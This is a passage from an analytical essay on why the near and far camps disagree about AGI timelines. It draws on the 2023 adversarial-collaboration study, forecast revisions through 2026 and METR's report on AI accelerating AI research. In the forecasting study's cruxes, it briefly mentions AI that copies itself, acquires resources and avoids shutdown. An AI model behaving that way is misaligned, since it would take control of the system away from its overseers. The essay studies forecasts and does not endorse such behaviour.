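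In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander went through the claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" and said it was about recursive self-improvement, which he and his colleagues expected to begin within two to ten years. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as "something of a sideshow".

They answered that self-improvement was Alexander's crux, not theirs. They had seen little reason to discuss it because they think the main bottlenecks lie outside AI. They thought he had mostly talked past them in his reply, and they declined to answer it in detail because they would probably talk past him too.

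The two worldviews can lead people to different conclusions from the same fact, such as the slow development of self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these cars took more than two decades to develop, because they had to become safer before they could collect more data on real roads. They take this as a sign of how slowly AI will improve wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He takes the two decades as evidence only that existing AI needs far more data than people do, which better AI could change.

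They also mean different things by human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because they count the tools and training people use as part of human ability. By their definition, better software makes a team more able even if its members' brains stay the same.

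The *AI 2027* team has also asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and regards their lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios are useful only to someone who already accepts the *AI 2027* worldview. In their own view, the future depends too much on what people and institutions decide for such scenarios to be useful.

The idea of two worldviews explains these exchanges well, but translating between the worldviews is easier than it implies. Once someone explains what "human ability" includes, it is clear that Alexander was criticising a claim about brains, while Narayanan and Kapoor were making a claim about people with tools. After the July 2025 workshop, the two sides wrote a joint essay in terms both accepted.

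Self-improvement is also closer to a shared crux than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. Whether AI achieves it still matters more to Alexander's view than to theirs.

### Can a worldview be tested?

Talk of worldviews can protect a claim from evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call their central claim "almost tautological" to people who share it, and they think a breakthrough should count against it no more than GPT-5's disappointing launch counted for it. That is consistent, but it means no new model can test the claim. If someone who holds such a view can also dismiss objections as products of another worldview, it is hard to see how they could ever find out they were wrong.

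The near camp can also explain away evidence against its view. When critics find something AI does badly, people in this camp can answer that automated researchers will soon fix it, and when a predicted date passes, they can choose a later one. Alexander wrote that the strongest reply he and his colleagues could give to Narayanan and Kapoor was their "entire corpus". That may mean only that their case is long, but an opponent can't easily refute an entire body of work.

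Both sides have also made claims that could turn out to be false. The *AI 2027* team publishes dated forecasts with probabilities. Besides their prediction about election forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their planned early warning system could also produce evidence against their views.

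But they say that the core of their thesis is how technology affects society, not any specific effect, so it is unclear how much of it they would have to give up if AI became much better than people at forecasting or persuasion. They could make the test fairer by saying in advance how much they would give up.

### Eight weeks of argument

Debates and replies may fail to resolve disagreements because people don't spend enough time on them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more thorough method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results.

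The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It was not about when AGI would arrive, and the two groups almost agreed about something close to AGI. The median probability they gave that AI would outdo people's mental abilities in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the group worried about AI.

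The project had 22 participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

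The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The best at bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair from opposite groups, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael:

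| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their forecasts gives the discovery a probability of about 22 percent, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

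The expected gap is about one point, or 5 percent, smaller than before. It shrinks only because Yael would become somewhat less worried if evaluators didn't find these abilities. If they did find them,Blake and Yael would be further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

For another pair, though, the same question would remove 23 percent of the disagreement. Many popular topics were of little use to either group. For example, the median participant in each would not change their estimate at all if US growth averaged 4 percent from 2023 to 2030.

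Much faster economic growth would change most participants' minds, but in opposite directions. Ten said that if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a year before 2070, they would think a catastrophe more likely. Eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their minds. Some argued that such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, while others took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI. Jern and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement, which arose within each group as well as between the groups.

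### Whose opinion counts?

For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from about 0.1 to 1 percent.

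In Aumann's theorem, people come to agree because they treat each other's opinions as evidence. The participants did this mainly with people who already reasoned like them. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups started with different priors, got little new evidence from talking, and didn't trust each other's reasoning enough to learn much from each other's opinions.

They also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the idea that when a more intelligent species arrives, others often die out, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the continents.

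The two groups even used the same kind of argument to reach opposite conclusions. Many sceptics said that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there were five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. Members of the worried group said that a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and the same arithmetic would then give survival about a 3 percent chance. We can't tell from the arithmetic which series is the right one to start from.

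A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested a simpler reason for the difference in style. Sceptics can point to history, in which AI has never destroyed anyone, while people who expect a break with history need theory to explain why it will happen. If so, the worried group may have no general preference for theoretical arguments. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

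The two groups were closer about the long run. They gave these median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and extremely low well-being:

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

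The figures for each period don't add up to the totals because they are medians, which don't have to sum. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become far more capable than people in every important respect. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

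The study is a limited guide to the AGI debate. It was small, it took place in 2023, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who strongly disagreed. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast such distant events well.

The participants weren't very good at predicting what would change their minds. The worried group mostly didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, but the main reason they gave for lowering them was greater political attention to AI. When they spent ten minutes on what it would mean if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37 percent. When they spent an hour on it, the figure was 17 percent, lower than their original estimate.

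### Incentives and loyalty

Each camp can explain the other's stubbornness by its motives. A critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, the critic included, would like it to be true. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argues that AI safety researchers have a strong reason to believe their own arguments, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. The commenter thinks superforecasters have less to lose by changing their minds.

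Such motives exist on both sides. AI companies gain when people believe AGI is near, and safety researchers may find it easier to get funding if donors believe it. People whose jobs or savings depend on the world staying much as it is have reason to hope that AGI is far. A superforecaster whose reputation rests on not getting carried away could find it embarrassing to join the alarmed side. Narayanan and Kapoor call their essay one of the most influential things they have done, renamed their newsletter after it and are turning it into a book. The *AI 2027* team is just as closely associated with its scenario. All of them would find it awkward to change their minds completely, though it might also win them some respect.

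If the two sides' motives are about equally strong, they are a reason to trust everyone's confidence a little less, but not to favour either side.

Motives are also a poor explanation for the 2023 study's result. Participants earned an hourly fee for up to ten hours a week, whatever they concluded, and Rosenberg and colleagues published their comments under invented names. Participants could have changed their views a lot without public embarrassment, but almost nobody did.

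Loyalty to a group is harder to rule out. Participants said they would follow their peers, which could mean that they wanted to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of surprising new evidence. Both groups trusted their own side more. The sceptics seemed less willing to learn from the other side, since a change of mind among the safety researchers wouldn't have moved the median sceptic at all. That comparison is a little unfair to the sceptics, because the researchers would have been moving towards the sceptics' view, and an estimate of 0.1 percent has little room to fall.

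Groups can also influence people who aren't trying to fit in, because a person's group determines which arguments they hear. Dorst notes that people can often predict how their opinions will develop from where they live, whom they know and where they work. Someone who takes a job at an AI company can probably guess that they will come to expect AGI sooner, and someone who joins a circle of AI critics that they will come to expect it later. If they expect to learn facts that justify the change, then under the standard rule they should move part of the way now, but if they expect only to hear one side more often, they should plan to discount what they come to believe.

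## What has changed minds so far, and what would do so next?

Events seem to have changed more minds about AI than arguments have. Eight weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's views in the 2023 study, but since then several well-known forecasters have publicly shifted their AGI dates by years, some of them in both directions.

### Later, then earlier

The *AI 2027* team began by moving away from its own scenario. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen all gave later median dates for strong AGI in November 2025 than they had in April. In 2026 the team's dates came closer again:

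| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Third forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 (Larsen) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 (Halstead) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 (Halstead) |

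The last change is bigger than it looks, because replacing researchers is a harder milestone than replacing programmers. In August, Lifland gave AI only an even chance of replacing a company's programmers by January 2030. Three months later, he expected it to replace the company's researchers in 2027.

The team has explained most of these moves. In early 2026, new models continued the fast growth in time horizons that had begun in 2024. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent reliability, and now thought one year would be enough. The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic.

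It is a good sign that the forecasters have moved in both directions, since people who only wanted to defend a scenario would find reasons to move one way. But the medians alone make the August forecasts look more precise than they were. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of not arriving until after October 2070.

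The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel moved much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its members in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale. These are the average answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
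| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, 15 percent of all participants moved up and 11 percent moved down. But the gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 points.

Such small changes may be reasonable. The experts' average was already close to level 8, which includes electricity, and nine months of news should affect a forecast for 2040 less than one for 2027. The panel also answered before most of the year's big results in mathematics.

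Its short-range forecasts soon looked too low, though. In the same spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon (the length of task that AI completes four times in five) to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours.

### Whose forecasts were too slow, and whose were too fast?

Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts shows a difference between what AI can do and what it has done to the economy:

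| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
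| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two were higher than most. He thinks one of his mistakes was about the shape of the curve. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has risen from 2 to 4 percent will double again, though it is natural to expect only another two points. A score of 10 percent would then rise to 20 percent next, instead of 12.

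However, "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly good. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were somewhat too low for simple computer tasks (60 percent against an actual 72.6) and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The large misses that Todd describes were mostly about 2026, or came from forecasters who hadn't realised how fast the trend already was.

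Some predictions from the near camp also came true late. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably good arguments that AI might reach an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours early in 2026, about half a year late.

The events predicted in *AI 2027* have been late by a similar proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared measurable events with the scenario and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August 2026 they put it at 70 to 90 percent. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 80 percent, by the same arithmetic, it would be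 between about June 2027 and September 2028.

The people who made the predictions also graded them, and the grades depend on how one counts. The 65 percent figure averages over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent. The team cares most about how much AI speeds up AI research, and there Lifland and colleagues calculate that, by METR's estimate, reality is five months ahead of the scenario.

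Predictions about jobs and companies have done worse. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), published by the anonymous website Intelligibberish, gives this prediction four out of ten, which seems about right. Agents arrived and some companies used them, but nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on their firm's productivity over three years. The prediction is hard to refute, though, because Altman said only that this "may" happen.

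In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has since conceded he was wrong about radiologists' jobs. AI made radiologists more productive, and hospitals kept employing them.

Kokotajlo's record fits both sides of this pattern. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay describing how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they think technical progress is easier to predict than its effects. His mistakes don't show that the effects will stay small. *AI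 2027* places most of them after AI has automated research, so it is too early to test its main predictions about society.

### Sceptics after a year of breakthroughs

Some critics of the near camp have conceded part of its case. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams broadly accepts the camp's view of the direction in which AI is heading, and treats the speed and scale of the change as a separate matter. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans.

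Others accept what AI can do now but reject predictions about what will follow. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) writes that "A.I. isn't vaporware. But the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is." (Vaporware is a product that a company announces but never delivers.) Karpf complains that "AI" now covers everything from spam filters to machines that don't exist, so the success of existing tools makes the imagined machines seem more real. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) was still making the sceptical case about recursive self-improvement in late September.

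Gary Marcus made the clearest mistake. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus later called GPT-6 Astra impressive, but he regards it as support for what he has said all along about symbolic models. He may be right, but then both a failure of AI and a success of this kind would count in his favour.

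Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a better test because neither of them can reinterpret it so easily. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in August, which looks like strong evidence that AI can do the task or soon will. Marcus nevertheless wrote in September that he knew of no task on the list that AI had completed. It is less clear whether AI can write Oscar-calibre screenplays, which is another of the tasks. Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, so the result may depend on what judges think of AI's writing.

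Arvind Narayanan has shifted his view slightly. In 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would apply even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement caused a sharp break with the past. He still thought nothing a company achieves in its lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

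In September Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research AI now does. Many people took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan thanked the company for its openness but did not change his mind. He pointed out that giving AI a task doesn't guarantee that the whole process will be automated, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress.

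His main evidence was software. A year earlier, people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all of a company's code, output would increase enormously and engineers would be obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster and still employ engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He predicts that even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, there would be no abrupt change, because people would do the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

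This argument is good for ordinary software companies but less convincing for AI research, where the product is better AI, which may then do some of the work people couldn't hand over before. Narayanan's note also came before METR's November report, which looked at progress itself, not just how many tasks AI does.

### One report, two reactions

METR's report is the closest thing so far to a test that both camps had asked for. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on it, looked at unreleased models' results and interviewed about 15 employees. The doubled pace it estimated was for well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the doubling, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

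The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. There is hardly anything to explain if the figure is 1.1, but the *AI 2027* team's new dates might even be too cautious if it is 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the report confirmed what was already obvious and said it had moved many people towards earlier dates. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence, less than two weeks before offering its shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

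Salvaggio's suspicion is reasonable, but the timing doesn't make the estimate wrong, and METR disclosed how much Anthropic had removed. METR also disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor want an early-warning system for this kind of development. But if the evidence stays secret, a warning will mostly persuade people who already trust METR.

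### Can AI beat trained people at forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most testable prediction is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

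The forecasting half was holding up in early 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and a human baseline from 2024. On questions taken from prediction markets, the superforecasters' error score was 0.40, against 0.59 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this result. AI has also improved a great deal since then. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028.

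Even that would not quite refute the prediction. Many of the contest's questions are about weather, sport and financial data, and it doesn't let people work in teams or update their forecasts. Organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may win by luck. If each attempt had only a 2 percent chance of beating the human score by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would do so is

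1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

A fair test would give AI and a trained team the same new questions about wars, elections and treaties, and let both use software.

The evidence against the persuasion half is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

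But the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. A donation costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so persuading someone to donate isn't like talking them into a bad loan or out of their password. The exact prediction therefore still stands. The broader expectation behind it, that AI has little room to beat skilled people at persuasion, looks much weaker, and someone who held it in 2025 should believe it less now.

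### What Narayanan said would change his mind

Narayanan gave more specific conditions in April 2025, when Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, debated whether AI has to learn from slow and risky experience in the real world. Ajeya Cotra kept suggesting things that might happen, and Narayanan said how he would react:

- An agent that can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He would find this "super convincing", because he doesn't expect high costs to last.
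- A general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that sends emails and books flights well enough for him to want to use it. This would be "a big shift".
- An AI company that defers to AI across broad areas, with AI leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. He called this "really strong evidence".
- AI that learns a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a lab.

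The last is the most direct test of his theory. If training on games, code and simulations were enough to make AI good at messy work, the outside world would not limit its progress in the way he thinks.

As of December 2026, none of these has clearly happened, though some are closer. Astra taught itself unfamiliar games, but games were the easier tasks in Cotra's comparison. AI does much of Anthropic's research, but the public evidence covers tasks and speed and doesn't show AI running teams or budgets. As for assistants, none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work met the standard it expects of staff.

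Narayanan and Kapoor have helped build a test called CRUX. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces the project, which is led from Princeton and gives agents long, messy real-world tasks instead of benchmark questions. In the first test, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person stepped in once, which could have been avoided. In a later test of open-ended research, agents fell short in creativity and judgment. Narayanan says these weaknesses might soon disappear, so he doesn't base his argument on them.

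The app shows that an agent can do such a task, but not how often. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure:

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%

It would take roughly 300 successes in a row to be fairly confident that the true success rate is at least 99 percent, and nobody is likely to submit 300 apps to Apple for this purpose. CRUX can reveal new abilities early, but addressing Narayanan's objection about reliability will take cheaper tests that researchers can repeat.

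The assistant test could also change only one side's mind. Narayanan would have to reconsider if a reliable assistant appeared, but Cotra wouldn't have to if none did. She worries that companies will put most of their effort into AI that does AI research, earn just enough from products to keep going, and leave the perfect assistant until it becomes easy. On that view, AI could still be bad at booking travel even if an explosion were coming. Cotra wanted measurements from inside the companies, an idea Narayanan supported, but she doubted that outsiders would get them. A year and a half later, METR, where she now works, got some of those measurements.

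### What should change the near camp's mind?

Time horizons are the obvious evidence to watch, and a year without growth in them ought to push the *AI 2027* team's dates back. But it may soon be impossible to tell whether growth has stalled. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their paper that AI's research abilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Once AI can do nearly every task in a test, its score stops rising even if the AI keeps improving. By March, as Cotra explained, METR already had too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely.

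The team's August update has a more useful measure, the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made them twice as fast, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. This gives

speed-up = 1 + 2<sup>m/5</sup>

where m is the number of months since August 2026. The speed-up would be threefold in January 2027, fivefold in June and ninefold in November, and would reach 20 in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was earlier, partly because he also used other methods.

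If good trials in the summer of 2027 still found programmers working only twice as fast, the trend would have failed. People would need to agree on the trials first, because existing estimates differ so much that either side could pick the one that suits it. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026, while METR's randomised trial of volunteers had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

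Fast programming isn't enough for the *AI 2027* scenario, either. Automated research must also produce better AI much faster. Suppose that by the end of 2027 a leading company has handed nearly all its research tasks to AI, but its models are improving only twice as fast as before. That would be strong evidence against the *AI 2027* team's theory, even though its forecast about automation had come true, and Narayanan's argument about software would seem to hold for AI research too.

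The team also says that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate programming by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think they won't. Company researchers currently say they can. They have commercial reasons to say so, so a change in their view would be stronger evidence than their present confidence.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. That condition is fair, since the team is asking for a slowdown and shouldn't lose credit for getting one. But unless the team says in advance how much of a slowdown counts, almost any delay could be used to excuse a missed forecast.

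### Eight things to watch

The far camp has no common forecast, so the third column gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view unless it names someone else. The dates are rough.

| Observation | Near camp expects | Far camp expects | When it could be known | Does it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches top human scores on most of today's benchmarks | Yes | Yes, without replacing the workers | 2027–28 | No, it fits both |
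| The economy grows at an ordinary rate while AI falls short of top humans | Yes | Yes | Every year | No, it fits both |
| Time horizons stop growing for a year, on tests with enough long tasks | No | No firm prediction | Late 2027 | It would count against the near camp without confirming the other view |
| A company hands nearly all its research tasks to AI | Progress becomes several times faster | People remain the bottleneck, with no sudden break | 2027–28, if Lifland and colleagues are right | Yes, better than anything else here |
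| AI learns a messy real-world job almost entirely in a lab | Yes, at the latest once AI has automated research | No | Any time | Yes, if it happens |
| An assistant reliably books travel and plans events | Probably within ten years, perhaps only after research is automated | Much later | By the end of 2029 | Only if it arrives early |
| AI clearly beats trained teams with software at forecasting wars and elections | Yes, eventually | No | About 2028, with a suitable contest | Partly: it tests one prediction, not the core of the thesis |
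| AI can do eight of the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet | Brundage: yes | Marcus: no | End of 2027 | It separates Brundage from Marcus, but says little about how fast AI would change society |
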